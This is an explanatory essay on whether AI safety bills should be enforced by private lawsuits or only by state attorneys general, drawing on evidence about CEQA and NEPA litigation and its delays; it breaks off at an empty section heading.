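# Private Lawsuits and Attorney-General Enforcement in AI Safety Bills

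## How laws are enforced and why lawsuits worry the abundance movement

AI safety bills are proposed laws that put duties on the companies training the most capable AI models, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Some bills let only a state's attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, sue a company that breaks these duties, while others let private parties sue as well. The abundance movement is a loose group of writers and politicians who hold that rules and procedures keep the United States from building enough housing, energy and infrastructure. Critics in the movement warn that private suits would give opponents of AI a way to block it. They draw on experience with construction, where most of the blocking comes from one kind of lawsuit.

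Suppose a city approves an apartment building, and a neighbor asks a judge to cancel the permit because the city left a gap in its environmental study. No one has been harmed yet, and the neighbor isn't asking for money, but if she wins, the building stops. Now suppose a driver hits a pedestrian, who sues to make the driver pay the hospital bill. Only the pedestrian can bring this suit, because it is for harm the pedestrian has already suffered, and a win makes the driver pay without stopping anyone from driving.

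Both are private lawsuits, but they have little else in common. Describing how a law is enforced therefore requires specifying who may sue, when (before or after the harm), for what breach, and for what remedy.

### Four questions about any lawsuit

Under attorney-general-only enforcement, only the attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, can sue over a violation of the statute. If a company fails to publish a safety plan that the statute requires, a resident who notices can report it to the attorney general's office but cannot sue. A private right of action is a provision in a statute that lets private persons sue over violations of it. For example, a worker whose employer withholds overtime pay can go to court without waiting for a labor inspector to act.

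Legislatures decide who may sue to enforce a law, and some on both the left and the right have let a very wide range of people do so. Texas's S.B. 8 of 2021 bans abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and lets private people sue anyone who helps with one. *The Promise and Perils of Private Enforcement* notes that the statute relies exclusively on such suits. California responded with S.B. 1327, which, according to *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II*, lets any citizen sue gun manufacturers in some circumstances.

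In a citizen suit, a private party sues to make someone obey a public law, usually seeking a court order rather than compensation. For example, a fishing club might ask a court to stop a factory from discharging waste without a permit.

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others, and it applies even without a safety statute. In the Federalist Society's recorded discussion *Private Attorneys General*, Andrew Davis describes a claim like the injured pedestrian's as the classic private dispute, in which the remedy is purely individual. Most tort claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay, but a careful driver whose sound brakes fail without warning probably does not. Under strict liability, taking care is no defense, so a demolition firm that cracks a neighbor's wall with explosives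 has to pay for the damage even if it planned the blast well.

The kind of breach matters as much as the timing. The pedestrian has to show an injury and, usually, carelessness, while the neighbor has to show only that the city's study was inadequate, not that the apartments would hurt anyone.

The remedy may be an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to stop pouring concrete until the city has finished its study. It may also be money. Ordinary damages compensate for a loss that the plaintiff has to prove. Statutory damages are a fixed sum per violation, owed without proof of the amount of harm. CalMatters' *Private enforcement in Texas abortion law flips liberal California playbook* (2021), an opinion piece hostile to such laws, puts the sum at $4,000 per violation under California's rules on access for disabled people. A shop with five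 violations would owe $20,000 even if nobody could measure the inconvenience in dollars. Fee-shifting makes the losing side pay the winner's lawyers, often only when the plaintiff wins. A tenant with a $2,000 claim can then hire a lawyer whose work costs $15,000, because the landlord will owe the bill if the tenant wins. Legislatures use statutory damages and fee-shifting to make suing worthwhile for people who would otherwise let the matter drop.

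A private right of action determines who may sue, but not when, on what grounds, or for what remedy. A neighbor can block a project when the law lets her sue before any harm occurs, over a procedural flaw, and for an injunction. If she could sue only for money, she could make the project more expensive but couldn't get a court to forbid it.

*How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change*, a law review article, describes the lawsuits over the Purple Line, a light-rail project in the Maryland suburbs of Washington. A nonprofit of residents from wealthy Chevy Chase sued in 2014, arguing that the environmental review was deficient and that the line would destroy the habitat of an amphipod, a microscopic invertebrate. A judge enjoined the project. Later study found no evidence that the amphipod lived in the region, and the nonprofit sued twice more on other grounds, including the project's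 funding and its wetlands analysis. The line is years late and nearly $4 billion over its first estimate of $1.93 billion. Big rail projects go over budget for many reasons, so the lawsuits may have caused only part of the overrun.

### Why legislatures invited private suits

From the 1960s on, Congress and states with similar environmental laws deliberately gave private parties the powers used in the Purple Line case, mainly out of distrust of government. Civil rights lawyers had shown what private suits could do when officials were the problem. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama recounts in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) that the NAACP, a private association, had to bring the case that ended legal school segregation because segregationists controlled the southern state governments. The NAACP's successes inspired environmental lawyers,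 according to a Jotwell review of work by the historian Paul Sabin. *Beyond “Big Government”* describes how the organizations around the consumer advocate Ralph Nader set out to be a counterweight to both business and government.

*How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change* gives two reasons why Congress allowed citizen suits under the new environmental laws. The first was distrust. Members doubted that the Nixon administration would enforce the laws for long, and supporters of citizen suits feared that industry would "capture" the agencies meant to regulate it. The second was a shortage of staff. Senator Edward Muskie argued during hearings on the Clean Air Act that even well-staffed and well-intentioned agencies would struggle to monitor every potential violation. Private plaintiffs would bring their own money, expertise and information, and would keep suing when a new administration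 lost interest.

Some on the right also distrusted agencies. Senate Republicans made private lawsuits the main way to enforce the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, instead of giving a federal agency strong enforcement powers. According to Fukuyama, private enforcement cases grew from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. The count measures how much people used the new powers to sue, but it does not separate valid claims by workers from suits by homeowners protecting a view.

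### Vetocracy and adversarial legalism

Fukuyama uses "vetocracy" to describe a system in which many separate parties can each block a decision. In his 2013 essay for The American Interest, he mainly meant the way checks and balances keep electoral majorities from deciding things. His example was the government shutdown that October, when a minority wing of one party could threaten the working of the whole government. The essay treated litigation as a related but separate problem. His 2016 essay in the same magazine, *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure*, brought the two together. It described vetocracy as "rule by veto", in which very many players can stop the government from acting and there are few mechanisms to force a consensus. It also applied the word to single infrastructure projects, where a small part of the population can hold up something that serves the rest. His *California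 Dreaming II*, published in Persuasion, extends the word to suits against private projects, because California's environmental review law lets residents challenge those as well.

Robert Kagan, a political scientist and law professor at Berkeley, uses the older term "adversarial legalism" for making, carrying out and disputing policy through legal contests that the parties and their lawyers mostly control. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Regulation in a Litigious State*, he contrasts it with the "bureaucratic legalism" of continental Europe, where judges run the contest, and with methods that leave more to discretionary or political judgment. The United States uses those other methods too, but they operate "in the shadow of" adversarial legalism, a phrase of Kagan's that *The Same Only Different* quotes.

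A lawsuit can change what officials do even if it fails, and so can the threat of one. An early paper by Kagan describes American policy as shaped by costly court action "or the prospect of it". Fukuyama's 2016 essay in The American Interest explains that because courts can strike down an environmental review on procedural grounds, agencies try to make the paperwork impossible to challenge, which makes the studies longer and slower. He argues that this defensive padding does more damage than the decisions judges overturn.

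Kagan's standard illustration, which Fukuyama retells in both essays, is Oakland Harbor. In the 1970s the port planned to dredge the harbor for a new generation of container ships. It needed approval from several federal and state agencies, opponents challenged one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud, and each new plan brought more delay and higher costs. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original estimate. Rotterdam deepened its harbor around the same time and finished far sooner. The comparison is a good illustration, but two harbors are thin evidence. They can't show how often American projects are delayed like this, or how much of Oakland's delay came from the courts and how much from the number of agencies.

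Fukuyama's account of Germany is more useful for anyone designing a law, since it shows which features a legislature can change. A single authority there typically reviews a project in around six months. Few parties have the right to sue, they have one month in which to do it, and the case goes to expert administrative judges who do their own fact-finding. German residents get their say mainly through public involvement in the early planning. (Berlin's new airport ran years late all the same, as Fukuyama admits.)

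*Abundance* (2025), by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson of The Atlantic, brought the complaint to a wider audience. As EESI, an environmental policy organization, summarizes the book, Nader and his followers pioneered suing the government over unsafe mines, oil spills and toxic waste, and powerful laws such as the Clean Water Act followed. The tactic then spread until it became a routine obstacle, which Klein and Thompson call "democracy by lawsuit". They argue that the habits of the 1970s, when the country was building too heedlessly, now hinder rail lines and clean power. In a conversation with Governor Gavin Newsom of California, transcribed by PolitiQuote, Klein spoke of "a million different ways" for individuals, typically through nonprofits, to sue the government to stop it or to make it consider something new. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at Michigan and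 a leading thinker of the movement, includes "the ubiquity of court challenges" in a list of harmful procedures, which the Environmental Law Institute's *The Abundance Agenda* reproduces.

The book's main example is California's high-speed railway. The state expected to finish the initial phases by 2020 for $33 billion. It now plans a line from Merced to Bakersfield, which will not run before 2033, and the estimate for the full route between Los Angeles and San Francisco has reached $106 billion. The book's account of the project includes lawsuits, but also twelve years of environmental review, separate negotiations with each landowner, heavy paperwork for contractors and a yearly pause in construction around the holidays. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago whom Klein and Thompson interviewed, doubts that any single problem could explain fifty years of decline in American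 construction. The railway is better evidence of a problem with procedure in general than of one with private lawsuits.

Critics of litigation still accept it in some areas. In *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, Fukuyama accepts private rights of action in employment law, because violations there are hard for anyone but the affected workers to detect. He objects to them in environmental law, where impact assessments and other tools can uncover abuses without a plaintiff. Whether he supports private suits therefore depends on who has the information about violations.

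Kagan is even more cautious. When The Regulatory Review asked him what role litigation should play in regulation, he answered "As little as possible", and he agreed that adversarial legalism adds "suffocating costs" to valuable housing and infrastructure projects. But he considers it essential when officials push a project through without seriously considering its effects, or when a corrupt administration tries to repeal valuable protections. He proposes selective remedies, such as setting strict time limits on environmental analyses and moving land-use decisions from localities to governors or federal agencies. He also doubts that most environmental and safety regulations seriously impede innovation or growth, and calls that claim a political slogan. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of the abundance movement, argues that a public interest lawsuit is the last protection many poor and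 mostly minority communities have, and gives South Memphis as its example.

### Two tests for an enforcement design

These disputes yield two tests for any AI safety bill. The first is whether the bill lets one litigant stop a company from releasing a model when the company has broken no rule. Delay has to count as stopping, because a suit that holds up a release for a year may have most of the effect of an outright ban. At Oakland, the damage came from one challenge after another.

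Whether an enforcement design deters a dangerous release depends on how much the company would have to pay and how likely it is to have to pay. If skipping a safety test saves $10 million but carries a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million judgment, the expected cost is $5 million, so the company still has a financial reason to skip the test.

A design can pass one test and fail the other. If only the attorney general can enforce a statute, and the penalties are small fines with no injunctions, private opponents can't use it to block a developer, but a careless developer has little to fear. If any resident could seek an injunction over a page missing from a safety plan, the statute might frighten every developer, including careful ones.

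## What court records show about CEQA and NEPA lawsuits

Most of the environmental lawsuits that worry the abundance movement arise under two laws from 1970. CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act, requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires much the same of federal agencies. Private parties can sue under either law if they think the study was inadequate.

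Researchers have counted these suits many times, and their results seem to conflict. A foundation that defends CEQA reports that fewer than 2% of projects end up in court. A lawyer who wants to reform CEQA reports that the suits filed in one year challenged almost half as many homes as California builds in a year. Both figures can be accurate because of how a suit causes delay.

### A CEQA suit from start to finish

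Courthouse News' *Can reforms to a landmark environmental law help ease California's housing crisis?* (2025) describes the usual procedure when a builder needs a city council's permission to put up apartments. The city prepares an environmental impact report at the builder's expense, covering traffic, parking and the building's appearance as well as pollution and wildlife. If the report finds a significant impact, it must also list alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The city publishes the report, residents can object, and then the council votes.

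For CEQA's first two years, it was unclear whether the law applied to private construction. In May 1971, a planning commission in Mono County approved a permit for about six condominium buildings, each six to eight stories, near the Mammoth ski resort. Opponents appealed to the county's board of supervisors, lost in June, and went to court in July. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), six of the California Supreme Court's seven justices held that CEQA covers private projects that need a public agency's permission. The court also told judges to read the law broadly to protect the environment. Jennifer Hernandez, a land-use lawyer at Holland & Knight and a persistent critic of CEQA, complains in her third study of CEQA lawsuits, *In the Name of the Environment Part III*, that courts still cite this instruction when they demand more than the statute's text does.

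Almost anyone can sue under CEQA. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Inequalities of California's Environmental Quality Act*, a person or company need only be "beneficially interested" in the project or assert a public interest in environmental quality. In 2011 the California Supreme Court let a coalition of plastic bag manufacturers challenge a local ban on plastic bags under the law. A new group can also sue without disclosing its members or funding.

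The suit is against the agency, but the builder usually pays for the agency's defense. Hernandez reports that the trial court typically takes 18 to 24 months and that a case with appeals takes four or five years. In most lawsuits, a plaintiff who wants to stop something during the case needs a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must persuade a judge that they will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and the judge can require a bond to cover the cost of the delay. CEQA petitioners usually don't need an injunction, because lenders and investors won't fund a project while a suit is pending. An opponent can therefore pay a small filing fee and delay a project, even one that has broken no rule, before any judge has considered the merits.

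Lenders stay away partly because nobody can predict who will win. Hernandez reviewed fifteen years of appellate decisions and found that agencies lost about half. She has an interest in making the law look erratic, but two law professors who had long defended CEQA cited her data in a court brief and called the uncertainty "universally acknowledged".

A petitioner can win by being right about only one part of the report. The usual remedy is to rescind the approval. The city then has to redo the review, take comments and vote again, and opponents can sue over the new version. Mott Smith, a Los Angeles developer, told Courthouse News that each day of delay adds about $3,000 in loan interest, property taxes and upkeep to the cost of a $10 million project. By his reckoning, delay would add $5 million to the cost of a $100 million building in six months and $20 million in two years, even if the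 lawsuit fails.

A case in Berkeley over a single house took eleven years. The adjacent neighbors, the planning commission and the city council had unanimously supported the house. The family that wanted to live there won, but by then had raised its children elsewhere and never built the house.

### Two cases at UC Berkeley

UC Berkeley lost two important CEQA rulings within a few years, and both times the legislature changed the law to help it.

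In 2019 a group called Save Berkeley's Neighborhoods sued over a $126 million construction project at UC Berkeley. KCBS Radio reported that the group complained, among other things, that the university hadn't considered the side effects of growing enrollment. The trial court agreed that the environmental report had neglected the effects on traffic, noise, trash and emergency services. In August 2021 it ordered the university to freeze enrollment, which the law firm LCW says meant about 3,000 fewer places than planned for fall 2022. On March 3, 2022, the California Supreme Court voted 4–2 not to lift the freeze, in a one-sentence ruling. The university expected to lose $57 million in tuition. Planetizen's *U.C. Berkeley To Reduce Enrollment by Thousands, Court Decides* (2022) reports that the group said it wanted an adequate analysis of the effects of the university's projects, not to stop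 them altogether.

Lawmakers responded that same month with SB 118. The bill made existing court orders that froze enrollment unenforceable, including the one against Berkeley, The Bond Buyer reported. In later cases, a campus gets 18 months to complete a court-ordered environmental report before a judge can freeze its enrollment, according to Higher Ed Dive. Rigel Robinson, a Berkeley city councilmember at the time, used the case to argue that CEQA had become a way for special interests to exert "veto power over public projects".

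The other case concerned the university's plan to build student housing on People's Park, a contested site near the campus. The Regents, the university's governing board, certified an environmental report in September 2021, and a group called Make UC A Good Neighbor sued. The trial court ruled for the university. The Court of Appeal reversed in February 2023 because the report had failed to assess noise from loud student parties and the university had not justified leaving out alternative sites, according to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Make UC A Good Neighbor v. The Regents*.

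While the university's appeal was pending, the legislature intervened again, passing AB 1307 on September 7, 2023, with immediate effect. Under the law, environmental reports for residential projects no longer have to consider noise from human voices. KQED's *UC Berkeley Can Start Building on People's Park, California Supreme Court Rules* describes the bill as specifically tailored to this project. On June 6, 2024, almost three years after the Regents certified their report, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the university, as a summary on JD Supra explains.

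Berkeley and the Sacramento Kings both had political allies in the state capitol, and the Kings, a basketball team, got an exemption from CEQA for their new arena. A builder of forty apartments has little hope of getting a law passed for its own project, so the worst outcomes probably fall on projects that get no news coverage.

### How a NEPA challenge differs

NEPA applies to federal decisions, so it covers a private project only if the project needs federal money, federal land or a federal permit. Opponents sue the federal agency in federal court, where they have to show an actual or imminent injury to themselves. NEPA requires the agency to study the harm but then allows it to go ahead. CEQA also requires an agency to reduce significant harm wherever feasible, and the agency can accept what remains only if it finds that the project's benefits outweigh it.

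About 95% of federal decisions need only a "categorical exclusion", a short finding that this type of action has no significant effects. Less than 5% get an environmental assessment, and under 1% get a full environmental impact statement. These are government estimates cited in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023).

Congress apparently did not foresee lawsuits over NEPA's environmental studies. Bennon and Wilson write that judicial review of the studies never came up in the legislative debates. The courts developed the rules for review themselves, most importantly in *Calvert Cliffs*, a 1971 case against the Atomic Energy Commission. The appeals court held that judges should check closely whether an agency had followed the procedure, but should leave the final decision to the agency. Since then, judges have tended to defer to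 agencies on topics the agencies studied and to be much stricter about topics they left out.

This gives opponents a reason to look for an impact or an alternative that the agency missed. Agencies respond by padding their impact statements defensively, a practice known as "litigation-proofing" that Fukuyama complains about. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most under 15 pages. Contentious statements now run to thousands of pages.

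A forest project in California shows how the time taken by each stage of a lawsuit adds up. *The Procedural Hangover*, a report from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors permitting reform, describes the case. In 2012 the U.S. Forest Service finished the paperwork for thinning and controlled burning on about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest. Conservation Congress sued in September 2013, arguing that the agency had neglected the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a federal court agreed and enjoined the project until the agency supplied more analysis. The court lifted the injunction in March 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in June 2019. In 2020, before the work had properly begun, a wildfire burned the whole site.

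The institute concedes that no one can say how much the delay contributed to the fire. The injunction was only part of that delay, lasting about 13 of the 69 months between the first filing and the last ruling.

### What the CEQA counts measure

Anyone who files a CEQA suit has to send a copy to California's attorney general within ten days. Hernandez requested every copy for 2010–2012, 2013–2015 and 2019–2021, so her studies cover nearly all suits filed in those years, including those that settled without a ruling. But she and her colleagues sorted the suits by type of project themselves, and anyone who wants to check the petitions has to make an appointment at her law office.

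In the first period, recognized environmental organizations filed only 13% of the suits. *In the Name of the Environment CEQA Litigation Abuse* found that 80% of the suits against construction targeted "infill", meaning sites in existing communities rather than open land. Her study of the second period looked closely at the Los Angeles region, where suits challenged nearly 14,000 homes. Of the apartment projects challenged there, 78% were in whiter and wealthier neighborhoods. In the third period she counted 512 suits, 198 of which challenged housing.

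Hernandez reports that suits filed in 2020 challenged about 48,000 approved homes, compared with statewide production of roughly 110,000 a year. This compares approvals with completions, and a large development may take many years to build after it is approved. She also says that a handful of suits over the three years "sought to block" more than a million planned homes. Those suits challenged regional and city plans, such as a Los Angeles plan with room for 456,643 homes. A plan only makes room for homes that someone may later propose, so it would be wrong to count these as a million homes held up.

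The Rose Foundation, an environmental foundation in Oakland, has sponsored rival studies. One of them, by the consultancy BAE Economics, found fewer than 200 CEQA suits a year statewide, with no increase since 2002, according to 48 Hills' *CEQA doesn’t add much to the cost of development*. The latest, *CEQA by the Numbers* (2023), covers the same three years as Hernandez's third study. It found 508 suits, equal to 1.9% of all projects under CEQA, and 23.8% of the suits challenged new housing, according to the California Native Plant Society's *CEQA Is a Scapegoat for California’s Housing Crisis*.

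The two sides agree almost exactly on the total number of suits but disagree on how many concerned housing, with about 121 by the Rose Foundation's figures and 198 by Hernandez's. Hernandez's count includes about 42 suits against plans and zoning rules, which may explain roughly half the gap.

They also use different denominators. If 508 suits are 1.9% of all projects, there were about 27,000 projects in three years. Most of those were presumably routine, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the risk for a six-story apartment building in a wealthy neighborhood. The Rose Foundation's report has a more relevant figure, which is that under 10% of the homes permitted in residential buildings in 2019 faced litigation. That is far below Hernandez's "nearly half" for 2020, but the two figures cover different years and have different bases, so both could be correct.

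Both sides have a stake in CEQA litigation. In *Rose Reports that CEQA's Perfect As Is*, a Fox and Hounds Daily reply to one of the foundation's earlier reports, Hernandez pointed out that two law professors who co-wrote the report still represented CEQA petitioners. Hernandez admits that she personally profits from the law's costs and delays.

### What the NEPA counts measure

The choice of denominator matters even more under NEPA, because so many federal decisions are trivial. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race found that one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation, and concluded that the burden "may be overstated". Bennon and Wilson object that categorical exclusions dominate this average. They searched legal databases for suits against 355 large energy and transport projects for which agencies had completed impact statements between 2010 and 2018, and found suits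 against 100 of them. That rate is also higher than an earlier estimate for all impact statements by the law professors David Adelman and Robert Glicksman.

| Decisions or projects counted | Share that opponents challenged in court | Study |
|---|---|---|
| All NEPA decisions | 0.2% | Ruple and Race |
| All decisions with a full impact statement | 20% | Adelman and Glicksman |
| Large energy and transport projects with a full impact statement | 28% | Bennon and Wilson |
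| Solar projects among these | 64% (of only 22 projects) | Bennon and Wilson |

The lower rows are more relevant than the first to whether lawsuits hinder construction. Solar projects were sued at a higher rate than new highways (26%), which fits poorly with the view that NEPA suits are mainly a check on polluters. Bennon and Wilson also found that projects that were sued were more likely to be cancelled. This is a correlation, and weak or unpopular projects may be more likely both to be sued and to be cancelled.

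The main evidence on who wins these suits and how long they take comes from two Breakthrough Institute studies. One of them, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which the institute's analysts prepared with lawyers from Hernandez's firm, examined 387 appellate cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. An average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal. The institute concluded that the suits mainly cause delay, since they take years and rarely change the agency's review.

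Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, criticized the study's design in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*. Most NEPA suits start in a federal district court, and some end there through a ruling or a settlement. A sample of appeals omits the suits that end there, so it understates the number of suits and overstates how long they take. The 4.2 years also include the time before anyone sued.

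The follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, answered part of this criticism by adding district court cases, bringing the total to more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, far less than the first study suggested, although 7% spent more than six years. For energy projects, the median time from final approval to final ruling was three years. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered more work in 26% of rulings. Biber objects in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that the sample still misses suits that left no decision in the legal database, which may well be the quick ones.

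He has a more basic objection to the win rates, which is that plaintiffs choose which cases to file and both sides choose which to settle. If agencies settle their weakest cases, the ones that reach a judge will mostly be cases the agency was going to win. Ruple and Race also found that agencies win NEPA cases only slightly more often than the government wins other civil cases, and that environmental groups do better than any other kind of challenger. An 80% win rate for agencies is therefore poor evidence for the suggestion in the institute's second report that the many losing suits were frivolous. The figures on time are more reliable, and a lawsuit can delay a project for years even if the developer wins.

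### Why few suits can go with a strong chilling effect

Suppose a hundred builders each consider a six-story apartment building, and each knows that the neighbors would sue. Ninety build three stories instead, eight give up, and two go ahead and are sued. Court records will show two suits against 92 projects, a rate of about 2%, but not the 270 floors left off the smaller buildings or the eight buildings never proposed. A city where neighbors rarely object and nobody worries about lawsuits could have the same rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the threat of lawsuits affects what gets built.

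There is some evidence that CEQA affects builders even when nobody sues. Courthouse News reports that some California developers avoided large projects because of the law and that others paid off homeowner groups to prevent a suit. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at UCLA, compares the law to "a holstered gun". In her second study, Hernandez notes that a project whose sponsor can't afford the review never wins approval, so nobody can sue over it. These are anecdotes and arguments rather than measurements, and most come from people who want the law changed.

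In Bennon and Wilson's sample, opponents challenged new highways far less often than solar projects, but the highways spent an average of 9.6 years in environmental review, compared with 2.4 years for solar. Bennon and Wilson favor an explanation based on whose money is at risk. A solar company loses money every month it waits, so it finishes the study quickly and accepts the risk of a lawsuit. A highway department is spending public money and can keep revising its study until opponents have little left to challenge. If they are right, the lower rate of lawsuits against highways partly reflects years of defensive paperwork, a delay that lawsuit counts don't include.

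Ruple and Race noticed the same pattern across agencies but drew the opposite conclusion, that careful reviews prevent lawsuits and hurrying them may therefore lose more time than it saves. Both explanations fit the correlation, and the data don't show which is right.

Sponsors also seem to consider the risk of lawsuits when choosing projects. Federal projects were less likely to be canceled in states with their own strict environmental review laws, such as California and New York. Bennon and Wilson suggest that sponsors in those states may propose only projects with very strong political support. The data would not include any projects they held back.

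Biber proposes collecting every proposed project in an important category, such as transmission lines, and following each one through approval and any litigation. This would show what share of projects are litigated, but he admits that it would still miss projects that were never proposed because people feared a lawsuit. He adds that the threat of a suit may improve some projects that never go to court, for example if an agency moves a road away from a wetland to avoid a fight. The number of lawsuits filed doesn't measure how many projects were deterred or improved in these ways.

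### How courts and legislatures have cut the laws back

For years Congress mostly changed how agencies write environmental studies and left court review of them alone. Senators' bills for broader reform failed in 2022. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set page limits and a two-year deadline for environmental studies. It also barred NEPA suits against one project, the Mountain Valley Pipeline.

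The Supreme Court made the larger change on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned oil railway in Utah. Steptoe & Johnson's *Infrastructure Projects Win a Victory in the U.S. Supreme Court* explains that environmental groups had argued in such cases that agencies must consider more than a project's immediate effects. The Court ruled for the railway and told judges to defer to agencies' decisions about what to study. All eight participating justices agreed with the result, but three did not join the majority's reasoning, and Justice Gorsuch took no part (Milbank 2025).

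Lower courts have followed *Seven County*. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of decisions and found a strong and consistent trend toward deferring to agencies on nearly every aspect of NEPA review. Agencies can still lose if they break a specific regulatory requirement or fail to explain their approach. The ruling should make it harder for challengers to win by arguing that a study left out a topic, which should give agencies less reason to litigation-proof their studies. But opponents can still sue, and agencies were already winning most cases, so the time saved will depend on whether judges resolve suits faster and whether agencies are willing to write shorter studies.

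On June 30, 2025, Governor Newsom signed AB 130 and SB 131 as part of California's state budget. AB 130 exempts high-density housing from CEQA unless the site is environmentally sensitive. Cities and counties now have at most five months to review and vote on a proposal for exempt housing. *California rolls back CEQA in bipartisan win for abundance agenda* (Rutzick, 2025) lists the nine exemptions that SB 131 adds: health centers and rural clinics, childcare centers, advanced manufacturing, food banks, farmworker housing, clean water projects, wildfire prevention, broadband and parks. Rutzick writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigned against the old rules.

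An exempt project doesn't need an environmental report, so petitioners can't sue over flaws in one. Opponents can still argue that a project doesn't qualify for the exemption. Daniel Golub, another Holland & Knight lawyer, expects them to try, though he thinks developers now have "a much clearer pathway" to winning. Douglas Carstens, an environmental lawyer who often files CEQA suits, objected that the legislature had pushed the changes through in three days.

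Hernandez had instead asked the state to end anonymous suits, bar repeat suits over projects that had already completed a review, and have judges order more study without rescinding the approval. Those changes would have applied to CEQA suits over every project, whereas the exemptions help only the kinds of project on the list. The exemptions do let researchers test whether the threat of lawsuits was suppressing apartment buildings. If it was, builders should now propose more of them on exempt sites than on sites where CEQA still applies. Interest rates and construction costs will complicate the comparison, but unlike counts of filings, it can detect projects that no one would have proposed under the old rules.

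## Does the objection to environmental lawsuits carry over to AI bills?

Lawsuits under CEQA and NEPA can delay a project for years because the project needs a public approval that a judge may cancel. Critics of private lawsuits over AI expect them to hurt AI developers in much the same way. No single author makes the whole argument, but most of it appears in two publications from 2025.

### The objection and who makes it

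Kevin Frazier's *From Paralysis to Progress* applies the ideas of the abundance movement to AI law. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that procedures meant to ensure safety or fairness end up favoring those with the time and money to master them. Zoning hearings, for example, draw homeowners but not future tenants. Agencies often lack the staff to run the procedures, and compliance takes money and expertise that could have gone into the project itself. Delay and unpredictability deter some people from applying at all. Frazier calls the result "procedure-induced paralysis" and expects it from audits under New York's RAISE Act (then still a bill), reporting duties in Colorado, and an oversight body that Vermont had considered.

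Frazier doesn't discuss lawsuits. They are the subject of Goldberg and Hansen's *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, which the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, published in October 2025. Philip Goldberg and Josh Hansen want states to give government lawyers the exclusive power to enforce any AI statute. Put together, the objection runs like this:

1. A private right of action lets people sue an AI company over a breach of the statute even if the breach did them no harm.
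2. Lawyers would bring such suits for the fees, and opponents of AI would bring them to obstruct it, so neither would choose cases by the public interest.
3. Defending a suit is slow and expensive and the outcome is hard to predict, so a company that has broken no rule may still settle or give way.
4. Developers who expect this will delay or withdraw some products and never begin others.
5. Private rights of action in AI statutes would therefore let opponents block AI much as neighbors block apartment buildings.

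Goldberg and Hansen argue for the claims about uninjured plaintiffs, fees and settlements, and Frazier argues that delay deters people from starting. The idea that opponents would sue to obstruct comes from experience with construction. Neither publication draws the comparison in the conclusion. Frazier compares housing rules with AI audits, while Goldberg and Hansen take their examples from consumer, disability and privacy law and never mention CEQA or NEPA.

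Goldberg and Hansen disclose on their last page that both work at the law firm Shook Hardy & Bacon. Goldberg is managing partner of its Washington office, and Hansen belongs to its Privacy Compliance and AI Governance Group, whose clients presumably include companies that AI statutes would regulate. The Progressive Policy Institute's press release, *New PPI Report Warns* (2025), calls Goldberg a senior fellow and Hansen an "AI governance attorney" without naming the firm. Frazier's ties to industry are looser because they are past jobs rather than current clients. According to a biography from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), Frazier worked at Google, Verily and Cloudflare before graduate school and later did research with the Institute for Law and AI.

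### Four separate complaints

Goldberg and Hansen have four complaints about private suits, and each would justify a different change to a bill.

They complain most about plaintiffs without injuries. Under the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, a consumer can recover up to $1,500 per message without showing any inconvenience, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67% more than the year before. One self-described "tester" filed more than 600 suits in five years against hotels where she did not intend to stay, alleging that their websites violated disability law. But legislatures and voters can require an injury without abolishing private suits. California's voters did so in 2004, after lawyers sued travel agents for leaving license numbers off their websites. Since then, a plaintiff under the state's consumer protection law has had to show a loss of money or property. Goldberg and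 Hansen accept suits by injured people seeking compensation, although they think existing laws already allow such suits.

The pressure to settle comes mostly from multiplying a fixed sum by a large number of people. In one case over unwanted calls, the verdict was $925 million, though an appeals court later sent the damages back for review. AI products can have far more users than that case had calls. If a statute set damages of $1,000 per user and a chatbot with 50 million users lacked one required disclosure, the company would face a claim for $50 billion. Few boards would risk a trial over that amount, even with a good defense. A legislature could remove this threat by capping statutory damages or leaving them out.

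Goldberg and Hansen offer less evidence on inconsistent rulings. They note that two federal appeals courts treat merely receiving a text message as an injury, despite Supreme Court decisions that seem to require more, but they don't measure how often courts disagree.

The complaint that lawyers sue for profit weakens the comparison with CEQA. A neighbor who sues over an apartment building wants to stop it, whereas a lawyer who lives on settlements needs the company to stay in business and pay. Such a lawyer can make AI more expensive but has no reason to stop it. People who want money may also threaten to block a project, but only if they have the power to block it. Data4Democracy's *How Regulation by Litigation Strangled American Abundance* describes a hotel developer who accused a rival of using environmental challenges to extort payments.

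Goldberg and Hansen prefer public enforcement because an attorney general can investigate before suing and let a company fix an honest mistake. They cite California's attorney general, who said in 2021 that his office had brought companies into compliance in 75% of the cases where it sent a notice under the state's privacy law. The figure is the office's own and covers only violations the office detected.

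### Comparing the suits

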